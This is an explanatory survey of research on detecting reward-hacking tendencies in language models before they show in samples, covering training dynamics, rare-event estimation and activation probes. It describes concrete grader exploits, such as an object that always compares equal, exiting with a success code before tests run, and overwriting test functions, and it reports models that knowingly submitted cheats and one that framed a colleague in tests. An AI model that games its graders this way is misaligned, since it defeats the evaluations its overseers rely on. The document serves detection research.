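# Reading reward-hacking tendencies from a language model's internals before they appear in samples

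## What is a reward-hacking tendency that has not yet shown itself?

Reward hacking happens when an AI system earns a high score from its grader while failing the task the grader was meant to assess. In language models, researchers have studied it mostly in programming, where the grader is usually a set of tests run on the model's code. Code can pass these tests without solving the problem.

Suppose a model is asked to write a function that sorts a list, and the tests use Python's `==` operator to compare each result with the right answer. Python lets programmers define how `==` works for a new kind of object, so the model can return an object that always counts as equal instead of a sorted list. Every test then passes, even though the list is still unsorted. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) covers both this trick and a cruder one, in which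 the program ends the test process with a success code before any check runs.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked a coding model as it learned to return the always-equal object during training. At step 20 the model wrote code that actually sorted. By step 40 it returned the object instead, and its written reasoning described this as a correct solution. At step 140 the model wrote in its reasoning that the object did not solve the problem but would pass the tests, and that it would submit it.

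In such a case, the proxy reward is much higher than the gold reward. The proxy reward is the score that training uses, here the share of tests that the code passes. The gold reward is the score that a complete check of the intended task would give. Beigi and colleagues count an attempt as a hack when its proxy reward is at least 0.8 and its gold reward is below 0.1, both on a scale from 0 to 1. These terms predate coding agents. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" scoring model in place of human judges and trained other models to imitate it. As they optimised for the imitations' scores, the gold score first rose and then fell.

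Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if some change in behaviour raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. In their example, a cleaning robot is rewarded only for cleaning the attic. It scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, though its owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. They also proved that, over all possible behaviours, including randomised ones, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank behaviours identically or one gives every behaviour the same score. An imperfect grader therefore nearly always leaves room for hacking in principle.

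Real test suites leave a good deal of room for reward hacking. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs, and asked an AI model to write patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug. The tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix in 22.4% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 and 57.8% with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some of those differences may be harmless. Counting only patches that behave differently on an input described in the bug report lowers the figures to 8.2% and 21.8%.

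### Three things "latent" can mean

A tendency to reward hack is a property of the model, separate from any loophole in the grader. Such a tendency is usually called a propensity, meaning how likely a model is to do something unprompted in a given kind of situation, as distinct from whether it can. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that can assign staff to tasks optimally but does it badly because it favours one gender or age group.

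A latent tendency to hack may mean that a model can hack when asked, that it would occasionally hack without being asked, or that it would start hacking after a little training. These meanings are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence.

Hacking on request is the simplest to test, because a tester can describe the loophole, ask the model to use it, and see whether it succeeds. Success is evidence that the model can hack, but models that perform similarly on this test can differ in how often they hack unasked. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning two families of open models on one set of exploits and testing them on others. After fine-tuning, the Qwen models hacked more only when explicitly asked to, while the GPT-OSS models hacked more whether or not they were asked.

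In the strict sense, a model's propensity to hack is its tendency to hack without being asked. The natural way to measure this is to let the model attempt many tasks with no hint that cheating is possible, then calculate its hack rate, the share of attempts that are hacks. A rollout is one complete attempt, including the model's reasoning and tool use. Sampling can easily miss a rare behaviour, because it may not occur in any of the rollouts.

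Whether a model will hack after a little training is harder to measure. The direct test is to run the training and watch, and a hack rate measured beforehand can be badly misleading. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the model may edit both the puzzle file and the file that checks it. Of eight models that went straight into training, two learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which happened to be hacks, before putting them through training. The fine-tuned models still began with hack rates near zero. Within 100 training steps several were exploiting the checker, and two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, peaked at 80 to 90%. Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned the same way, stayed near zero throughout.

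Beigi and colleagues found something similar in a model that was already hacking in about 40% of its rollouts. When they switched its training to the gold reward, the hack rate fell to 3%. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests, and within 22 steps the model was again hacking in a quarter of its rollouts. The original model had needed 164 steps to reach that rate. Part of that speed may be because the model still hacked in 3% of its rollouts, so training could reinforce those hacks immediately. Comparing a model at different points in its training is possible only because developers save copies, called checkpoints, as they go.

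In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) looked for all three kinds of tendency in the same models. They trained four open models on roughly 70,000 invented articles and posts describing three particular hacks, including the always-equal object. The trained models then named those hacks in 25 to 30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0 to 7% for the original models, so they had learned about the hacks. When given exploitable coding tasks without hints, the trained models hacked extremely rarely, and the original models never did.

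The researchers then trained the models on those tasks. Both Olmo models learned to hack reliably, and both GPT-OSS models failed to. In an earlier test, where the researchers spelled out the hacks in the prompt, the GPT-OSS models had hacked more than their originals, while the Olmo models generally had not. Predictions based on the prompted test would therefore have been wrong here, though four models with two training runs each are too few to establish a general rule.

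### What training against a grader can strengthen

All these experiments train models with reinforcement learning. The model produces several rollouts for the same task without being shown a solution, and a program scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the choices in high-scoring rollouts more probable and those in low-scoring ones less probable. In GRPO, which most of the experiments above use, "high-scoring" means better than the other rollouts for the same task.

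Verma's (2026) practitioner's handbook, *What Broke & Why*, compares reinforcement learning to sculpture, which can only carve what is already in the block. If a model never makes a certain kind of attempt, training can't reinforce it. Training also can't favor any rollout when all of them score the same, and Verma's first run stayed at a reward of exactly zero for 156 steps. The same applies to hacks. If one rollout in a group returns an object that compares equal to everything, while the rest attempt the task honestly and fail, the hack scores highest and becomes more likely. The developer may see only a healthy score. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held at 0.50 while the model's real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

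In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, question by question, allowing each model many attempts. Training mostly made the models more reliable on questions they could already solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model solved 96% of questions on the first try and the original solved 12%, but both reached 100% when given 2,048 tries per question. In the six main comparisons, questions that only the trained model could solve made up at most 2% of its successes.

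This limit is not strict, though. One of the trained models solved 48 questions that the original model had never solved in a thousand or more attempts, but no longer solved 175 that the original had. A language model assigns some probability, however tiny, to almost any text, so "never" here means "not in the samples drawn". These results also concern correct answers to reasoning problems. Applying them to hacks is an inference, though a natural one, because the grader does not distinguish hacks from correct answers.

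A successful hack can also develop from failed attempts. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let two small models overwrite the function that tested their code. From the first step, the models overwrote it in many rollouts, but with new tests that their own solutions could not pass. They drifted back to honest attempts, which mostly failed, and later returned to overwriting the function, this time replacing the checks with harmless print statements. Someone who counted only successful hacks at the start would have foreseen little of the later hacking.

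This is why developers would like to measure the tendency before training begins, when they can still repair the tests, clean the fine-tuning data or start from a different checkpoint. Their options are worse later. Khalifa and colleagues saw some models abandon correct solutions in favour of hacks, and Beigi and colleagues found that an honest reward suppressed hacking but did not stop it from returning quickly.

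### Why a few cheated tests might matter

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that reward hacking can lead to misbehavior beyond bad code, which is the larger worry. The team gave models knowledge of certain hacks, through prompts or invented documents, and then trained them on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments. Models that learned to hack these tasks also misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to them. Researchers call this pattern emergent misalignment.

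Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models, in the study that provided the Olmo and GPT-OSS comparison above. Their models hacked consistently but showed wider misbehaviour only in some cases. One Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials of a test designed to tempt it, yet its average across all the misalignment tests was 12.8%. A control model, trained in the same way but with the hacks disabled, also became somewhat more misaligned. In two of the four models, the invented documents alone had raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning. Hacking therefore leads to other misconduct far from consistently, but the possibility is serious enough to make an early warning worthwhile.

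### What there is to read inside a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for that token, usually thousands of them, called the activation. Anyone with the model's weights can record activations, including at the last token of a prompt, before the model starts its answer. Beigi and colleagues recorded them at that point.

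In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer reads a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. Later layers get the results of earlier ones from this stream, so most researchers measure there when looking for information that the model is about to use. They still have to choose a layer and a token, and the choice can change the result.

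The numbers in an activation can also be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. A direction is then an arrow in that space, which researchers hope stands for some concept, and an activation's score is how far it lies along the arrow. Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of everyday sentences, none about code, in which one sentence involved taking an illegitimate shortcut and the other did not. They derived a "shortcut" direction from the differences between the activations in 60 of those pairs. When they scored coding rollouts on it, the average rose over training along with the hack rate, while the direction itself hardly changed. A direction derived from ordinary sentences thus tracked cheating on tests, but the models were already hacking openly by then.

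Using a direction in a model's activations to detect a tendency earlier than that is much harder. If two models show no hacking in samples, but one later learns to hack and the other resists, the cause must lie somewhere in their weights and the training they are about to receive. That cause may not correspond to a single direction that anyone can find, and a direction that seems to work may respond to any mention of tests and graders. Samples are incomplete, but they record what the model does. The question is whether developers can learn anything about future hacking from activations that they could not learn from a large enough batch of samples.

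## How much can sampling miss?

Sampling a model and seeing no hacks puts an upper limit on its hack rate. If the model hacks in a fraction p of its rollouts, the chance that n independent rollouts contain no hack is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. After 10,000 rollouts without a hack, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

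A rate well below that limit can still matter. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that 10,000 rollouts contain no hacks. Training the model for 2,000 steps with 1,000 rollouts per step would then produce about 20 hacks in 2 million rollouts, even if training never raised the rate. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one hack before training, the tester would need about 300,000 rollouts.

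The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the training tasks. If the 10,000 rollouts are 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks, the tester learns little about a loophole that exists only in some other task.

Researchers interested in how hacking emerges deliberately study hacks in this range. *Steering RL Training*, a testbed for comparing remedies, targets hacks that the starting model shows at "extremely low or undetectable levels".

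### Why a single hack can matter

GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same task by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that rollout.

If one rollout in a group of eight hacks and earns 1, while seven honest attempts fail and earn 0, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The hack's advantage is then 0.875/0.33, or about 2.65, and each honest attempt gets about −0.38. If four of the eight pass honestly and the rest fail, each pass has an advantage of only 1. If all eight pass, one of them by hacking, every advantage is zero. Training therefore rewards a hack most on tasks that the model can't yet solve. For a lone success in a group of size G, the advantage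 is √(G − 1), or about 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64.

One update changes a model only slightly, so a single hack doesn't guarantee that hacking will spread. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems, using two sizes of Qwen3 model and two known loopholes. For each run, they recorded the onset of hacking, the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. A model with a higher hack rate before training sometimes took longer to reach onset, and repeated runs of the same recipe reached it at different steps. Using more rollouts per task brought onset forward, as the arithmetic above suggests. So even a perfect measurement of the initial hack rate would leave the timing uncertain.

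### Sampling from a model that hacks more often

There is a standard way to estimate a rare event's probability without waiting for it to happen. Importance sampling draws from a second model, called the proposal, in which the event is common, and then corrects for the difference. If P(x) is the probability that the original model produces rollout x, Q(x) is the probability that the proposal produces it, and h(x) is 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise, then with k rollouts drawn from the proposal the estimated hack rate is:

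(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

For example, suppose the original model produces a hack once in 100,000 rollouts and the proposal produces it once in 10. A hundred rollouts from the proposal will contain about ten copies of the hack. Each copy gets a weight of 0.00001/0.1, or 0.0001, so ten copies give an estimate of 10 × 0.0001/100, which is the correct 1 in 100,000. It would take several hundred thousand rollouts from the original model to see the hack even a few times.

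The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce everything the original model can, but an estimate from a modest sample can be far too low. If the original model mostly hacks in one way and the proposal almost always hacks in another, the sample will miss the original model's main hack. A rollout with that hack would have an enormous weight and correct the estimate, but the proposal produces such rollouts so rarely that the tester will probably never draw one.

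### EleutherAI's test on reward hacks

In 2026 EleutherAI applied this method to reward hacking, to see whether it could detect a growing tendency before hacks became common. The team generated about 1,200 programming problems covering 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own flawed checker, vulnerable only to that exploit, and each problem included a hint with enough information to use the exploit. One checker skipped every test if the code contained a certain phrase, and another supplied the right answer to any function that requested it. A solution counted as a hack if it passed the flawed checker and failed a secure one. The team used 14 types for training and 10 for testing, and dropped the other two because their problems were poor.

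The team fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on examples of the training exploits. They chose fine-tuning over reinforcement learning because it let them run many more experiments and gave a more predictable learning curve. They saved checkpoints during training and evaluated eight of them.

For the proposal, they fine-tuned another copy of GPT-OSS-20b, the donor, on examples that gave the test exploits straight after the question, with no reasoning. When they let the donor reason, it still hacked in about 34% of cases, and the plan usually appeared in its reasoning. In a method they call reasoning interpolation, they placed the opening words of that reasoning at the start of the studied model's own reasoning and let the model continue. These openings should still be plausible text for the studied model to produce, because both models come from GPT-OSS-20b and the donor's fine-tuning did not directly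 train its reasoning.

The donor's openings worked better than the alternatives. At the first checkpoint, five words from the donor led to a hack 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for five words written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were also much less probable under the studied model. Five-word openings from a donor in another model family, Qwen 3 8B, produced hacks nearly as often as the first donor's but were even less probable than Claude's.

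The team compared the resulting estimates with hack rates measured directly from 64 attempts per problem at the first five checkpoints and three at the rest.

| Checkpoint (training step) | Measured hack rate | Importance-sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.031% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 76 | 35% | 140% |
| 100 | 44% | 110% |
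| 228 | 61% | 110% |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were roughly 100 to 100,000 times too low. They approached the measured rates only once hacking was easy to detect by ordinary sampling. Some estimates exceed 100% because the weighted average isn't capped at 1. The measured rate at the first checkpoint is uncertain because it rests on two hacks in around 10,000 attempts, but that can't explain a 100,000-fold error.

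Four of the exploit types produced no hacks until checkpoint 25. At earlier checkpoints, the estimates for these types ranged from about 2 in a trillion to 7 in 100,000. The team had made roughly 4,000 attempts at those problems per checkpoint, so by the rule of three the true rate could have been anything up to about 8 in 10,000. All the early estimates fall below that limit, so the data can't show which of them were accurate.

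The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. For each exploit type, the team fitted a line through the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the hack rate would ever pass 10%. The AUROC was 0.90 with two checkpoints and 1.00 with three. Using openings from the Qwen donor gave 0.82 with three checkpoints, and using openings written by Claude gave 0.52, about the same as guessing.

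EleutherAI's researchers call this prediction task too easy. It had only 16 cases, and six passed the threshold. Eight of the other ten came from models that the team had never trained on exploits, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model trained to hack from models trained on something else. The training exploits also resembled the test exploits in style and format, while the control data did not, which probably widened the gap between the models. In practice, a developer has to predict whether a single training run will lead to reward hacking, and the model may find a loophole that nobody is monitoring. Only the two exploit types that stayed below 10% in the exploit-trained model resemble that problem, and two cases are too few to rely on.

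The published scores also lack a comparison with the trend in the hack rate measured by ordinary sampling. That rate had already risen tenfold between the first two checkpoints, so for the exploits that appeared early, ordinary sampling might have predicted the outcome just as well.

### Early hacks that look like accidents

To find out why the early estimates were so low, the team searched the reasoning behind the directly sampled hacks for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". No such word appeared in three of the four hacks at checkpoint 6, 35 of the 56 at checkpoint 15, and 32 of the 192 at checkpoint 44. Even at checkpoint 44, when the reasoning did contain such a word, the first one typically appeared about 40% of the way through.

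Most early hacks, then, seem to have come from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in code the flawed checker accepted. The donor's openings contain a plan to exploit the checker, so they lead to deliberate hacks. Those were not yet the main kind, so the method missed how most hacks were happening. The probability of a deliberate hack was rising, which may be why the trend still predicted the outcome.

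If a model's first hacks are accidents, there is no intent to cheat for a probe on activations, or any other method that looks for intent, to detect. Reinforcement learning would still strengthen those hacks, because the grader checks only whether the code passes. A developer could therefore find no sign of intent in a model that is about to learn to hack.

The evidence that EleutherAI's early hacks were accidental is limited, though, because a word search is crude and a model can use a loophole without saying so. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* tries to detect hacks where the written reasoning looks innocent. It measures how early in its reasoning a model already has enough to earn a high reward. If some of the early hacks were like that, activations might have revealed something that the text did not, but EleutherAI's study did not examine them.

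### Estimating events too rare to sample

Other researchers have studied rare outputs in general, some of them using activations. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fed random inputs of a specified kind to tiny transformers with one to four layers, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. The models were small enough for Wu and Hilton to check their estimates by running about 4 billion inputs of each kind.

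"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests two ways to estimate how often a model produces a given rare token. The first, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token. The second extrapolates from activations. Its main version records the final activations for n ordinary inputs and splits each into a part that favours the token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder to make n² artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the token. Both methods beat naive sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

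Wu and Hilton nevertheless wanted methods that don't depend on finding examples, because a program might misbehave only when a cryptographic hash of its input, such as SHA-256, equals one particular value. No feasible search would find such an input, but someone who understood the program could estimate the probability of misbehavior.

Later work has made the ranking less clear. Wu and Hilton's scoring could not handle an estimate of zero, so they adjusted each method's outputs using the known true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the benchmark with a score that needs no adjustment. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the original activation method tended to overestimate. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates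 about equally, a new activation method did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When it penalised underestimates much more, the original activation method did best. Someone checking for a dangerous behaviour might well prefer a score that penalises underestimates more.

In a very artificial setting, probabilities can even be estimated without samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculated how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer in simple networks with random weights. Using as much compute as about 5,700 samples would need, their method estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than that many samples could resolve, with a relative error under 30%. The guarantees cover only random networks, and they expect trained ones to need further ideas. The settings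 in all three studies are far from that of a reasoning model writing a complete program.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small set of test prompts to forecast how bad the worst prompt in a much larger set would be, even when no prompt in the small set caused trouble. They estimated each prompt's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour and found that the ten highest probabilities lie roughly on a straight line on a suitable logarithmic scale. Extending the line predicts the highest probability among more prompts. In tests on requests for dangerous information, they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

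A developer could treat training tasks as the prompts and forecast the hack rate on the most hackable one. But Jones and colleagues assumed that the large set of prompts comes from the same source as the small one, and that the model stays fixed. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so the second assumption fails. A follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), trains agents so that a small set of tasks gives a better forecast of their worst case in deployment.

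### What an internal signal has to beat

Newer methods need far fewer samples on full-length answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 313 harmful requests. Its single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. They then used importance sampling, drawing responses from a version of the model steered toward harmful answers by adding a direction to its activations. This matched the results of naive sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Rewording a request could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a hack rate measured on one wording of a task may not hold for another.

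In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimated how often Qwen 3 4B complies with harmful requests that it usually refuses. They blended its next-token scores with those of a copy whose tendency to refuse had been removed. With more of the copy in the blend, the model complied often enough to measure. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as they reduced the copy's share, so they extended the line to estimate the original model's rate. The method needed up to 30 times fewer rollouts than naive sampling to identify the requests that the original would occasionally comply with, and it outperformed importance sampling. A developer could try this with a copy trained to hack, though the straight line may not hold there.

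A third option needs only the model's outputs. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, find prompts that produce a mild form of a behaviour, search near them for prompts that produce a worse form, and multiply the probabilities of the steps to estimate how likely the worse form is. They tested this on overlong and repetitive answers, which vary in severity. Hacks are harder to rank by severity, but failed attempts could serve as an intermediate step, such as the tests that Wu and Tang's models rewrote but still could not pass.

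The SimHack simulator is the baseline to beat for predicting when hacking starts. It sorts rollouts into correct, hacking and other, uses a few reference runs to estimate how training changes the proportions, and then simulates a new run. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new recipes. On average, its prediction of a recipe's median onset was off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five real runs of the recipe. However, it needs earlier runs on the same tasks and a detector that can already identify the hack.

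Angell and colleagues build their proposal from activations, so sampling and reading a model's internals are not sharply separate. A developer needs to know whether a reading adds anything for the compute it uses. If a probe gives a warning where 1,000 naive rollouts show nothing, that is only weak evidence that it does, because a better sampling method might have given the same warning from 1,000 rollouts. A fair test gives both methods the same compute and the same checkpoints, and uses models that had similar training but turned out differently. Forecasts made during training need the same test, whether they use a model's answers to questions or its activations.

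## How is a direction for reward hacking built and read?

To build a direction for reward hacking, researchers collect texts that show reward hacking and texts that don't, run a model on both, and record its activations. The direction captures whatever separates the two sets, including any differences the researchers didn't intend.

Researchers often use contrast pairs, two texts that are as alike as possible except for the concept. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for deception this way. The system prompt described the assistant as either honest or deceptive, a user asked for a fact, and the assistant's reply began with the same unfinished true sentence in both cases ("The planet Pluto was reclassified as"). They recorded activations only on that shared fragment, so any difference in the activations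 must come from the system prompt. If they had also recorded activations on the system prompt itself, a probe could have succeeded by detecting the word "deceptive".

### From activations to a score

Let h be the activation at one layer and one token. The simplest direction is the difference of means, the average activation of the positives minus the average activation of the negatives:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

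Dividing v by its length gives a direction of length 1, written v̂. The score of a new activation is its projection onto that direction, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results:

s(h) = h · v̂

Anything the positives and negatives have in common cancels in the subtraction, which is why matched pairs help.

The main alternative is logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant b, and outputs a probability:

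p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts w and b to minimize the sum of −log p over the positives and −log(1 − p) over the negatives. The weights w also form a direction, so both methods produce linear probes.

The two directions can differ a lot. The difference of means depends only on the two averages, while logistic regression also depends on how the examples spread around them, and can put a large weight on a small but consistent difference. That often makes it the better classifier, but also makes it easier to overfit. With 200 examples and 5,000 numbers per activation, some linear classifier will almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights during training and test the probe on examples not used in training.

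### An example in two dimensions

Real activations have thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. As a simplified example, suppose an activation had only two numbers. The first measures how much the text talks about tests, and the second measures how strongly the model intends to exploit them. The positive examples are hacks in which the model discusses the tests at length, and their activations average (4, 3). The negative examples are ordinary coding answers, and their activations average (1, 1).

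The difference of means is (3, 2). Dividing it by its length, √13 or about 3.61, gives a direction of length 1, about (0.83, 0.55). The point halfway between the two means, (2.5, 2), has a score of about 3.19, which is a natural threshold.

The probe gets two new cases wrong. In one, at (4, 0), the model discusses the tests but refuses to cheat. This case scores 3.33, so the probe flags it. In the other, at (0, 3), the model exploits the tests without mentioning them. This case scores 1.66, so the probe misses it.

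More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because the problem is the choice of negatives. If the negatives were refusals that discuss tests, with a mean of (4, 0), the difference of means would be (0, 3). The direction would then measure only the intention to exploit, with a threshold of 1.5.

| Case | Activation | Original direction, threshold 3.19 | Refusals as negatives, threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
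| Average hack | (4, 3) | 4.99, flagged | 3, flagged |
| Ordinary coding | (1, 1) | 1.39, passed | 1, passed |
| Refusal that discusses tests | (4, 0) | 3.33, flagged | 0, passed |
| Silent exploiter | (0, 3) | 1.66, passed | 3, flagged |

A researcher who tested the original direction only on more hacks and ordinary answers would see it separate the two well and have no reason to suspect a problem.

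### Choosing a layer and combining tokens

A model has dozens of layers. To choose one, researchers usually build a direction at each layer, test how well it separates examples they held back, and keep the best layer. They need a third set of examples for the final test, because the best of 30 layers will look good partly by luck. In Bajwa and Poesio's 32-layer model, the best layer was 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and 20 for recognising that a conversation has high stakes.

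A probe gives every token its own score, but a developer usually wants one score for the whole rollout. Combining the token scores is called pooling. For scores s₁ to s_T, the common choices are:

- **Mean:** (s₁ + … + s_T)/T
- **Last token:** s_T
- **Highest few:** the average of the k largest scores
- **Attention:** a weighted average Σ aₜsₜ, in which training also determines the weights aₜ

The choice of how to pool token scores matters most when the evidence spans only a few tokens. Suppose a rollout has 500 tokens, and 10 in the middle, where the model decides to cheat, score 6 while the rest score 1. The mean is 1.1, barely above the 1.0 of a rollout with no cheating, but the average of the eight highest scores is 6. Pooling by the highest scores can give false positives, however, because a longer rollout has more chances to produce a few high scores by accident.

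Experiments on other concepts show that no pooling method is always best. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, got their best results from methods that use every token, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. Using only the last token consistently worked badly. Bajwa and Poesio found the reverse for sycophancy, because their replies followed a template in which only the final words showed whether the assistant agreed with the user. Averaging over the whole reply therefore diluted the signal. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, wanted to catch requests for help with cyberattacks inside very long prompts. Attention pooling raised too many false alarms on these prompts, so they designed a probe that learns several scoring directions and adds up the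 highest token score on each.

### AUROC and thresholds

The usual measure of a probe's accuracy is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Suppose three hacks score 5, 4 and 2, and two honest rollouts score 3 and 1. The hack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a hack and an honest rollout, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Ties count as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a result well below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank the examples backwards.

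AUROC depends on the test examples. Three of Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes reached 1.000 on held-out pairs of the same kind as their training data. On role-playing dialogues, where the assistant's answer itself was either honest or deceptive, the best of the five reached 0.706.

The mix of tasks can also inflate a probe's score. If some programming problems are much easier to exploit than others, the probe can do well just by recognising those problems. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing hacks only with honest attempts at the same problem, then averaging over problems. Of its 315 test problems, 239 had attempts of both kinds.

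AUROC measures only the order of the scores, so it doesn't show where to set a threshold or how many false alarms to expect. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On their test data, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the other conversations, it caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a problem when the behaviour is rare. If a hack detector performed equally well and 1 rollout in 1,000 was a hack, then among 100,000 rollouts it would catch 43 of the 100 hacks and raise 999 false alarms, so about 4% of its warnings would be right.

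Developers can place the threshold halfway between the two averages, as in the example above, or at a probability of 0.5. Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms on validation data, giving the most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic.

A threshold set on one kind of text may be wrong for another, since all the scores can shift up or down together. The same could happen between two checkpoints of one model, so a rise in the average score during training could reflect either a stronger tendency to hack or a shift in all the scores. Scoring some text unrelated to reward hacking at both checkpoints would help to distinguish the two.

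### Where the positives and negatives come from

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, used fine-tuning to label their data. They trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the same model, one on examples of reward hacking and the other on general instructions. They then recorded the model's activations with each adapter and trained a classifier to tell which adapter was in use. This method produces plenty of data without anyone judging individual answers, but it labels every token from the hacking adapter as reward hacking, even in an honest answer.

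*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) uses 103 rollouts from a single model, Qwen3.5-27B, on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an honest solution can't pass. The model hacked in 42 of them. An AI judge marked two kinds of passage, each about a sentence long: those in which the model was hacking and those in which it explicitly declined to.

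For each kind of passage, the researchers subtracted the average activation in the rest of the same rollout and averaged the results over rollouts. This gave them a hack vector and a decline vector. They scaled both to length 1, and the final direction is the difference between them:

u = (v̂_hack − v̂_decline)/|v̂_hack − v̂_decline|

The subtraction is needed because the two vectors overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 (1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular). Both kinds of passage tend to come when the model stops deliberating and acts, and the subtraction removes what they share equally. This resembles using refusals as negatives in the two-dimensional example. The match is imperfect because declining usually meant submitting the failing solution straight away, so the "decline" end of the direction still partly represents finishing the task.

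Labelling passages also means deciding whether a failed attempt counts as a hack, such as when a model deletes one failing test but still fails another. Jiang and colleagues labelled 173,561 rollouts from Qwen3-8B twice, once for any attempt at a shortcut and once only for shortcuts that fooled the grader. Where the model could edit the tests, probes trained on successes had an AUROC as low as 0.133 at recognising attempts, because they ranked many failed attempts below honest work. Failed attempts can be an early sign of hacking, as they were in Wu and Tang's models.

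Building a direction from labelled passages requires a model that already hacks, so this method can't warn of a model's first hack unless the direction comes from a different checkpoint. Wu and Tang's everyday sentence pairs avoid this problem. They kept the two sentences in each pair similar in length and phrasing, and recorded activations at the last token in layers 60 to 75% of the way through the model. In all 20 held-out pairs, the sentence about a shortcut scored higher. This shows that the direction works on similar sentences, but not that the model uses the same direction when it takes a shortcut itself.

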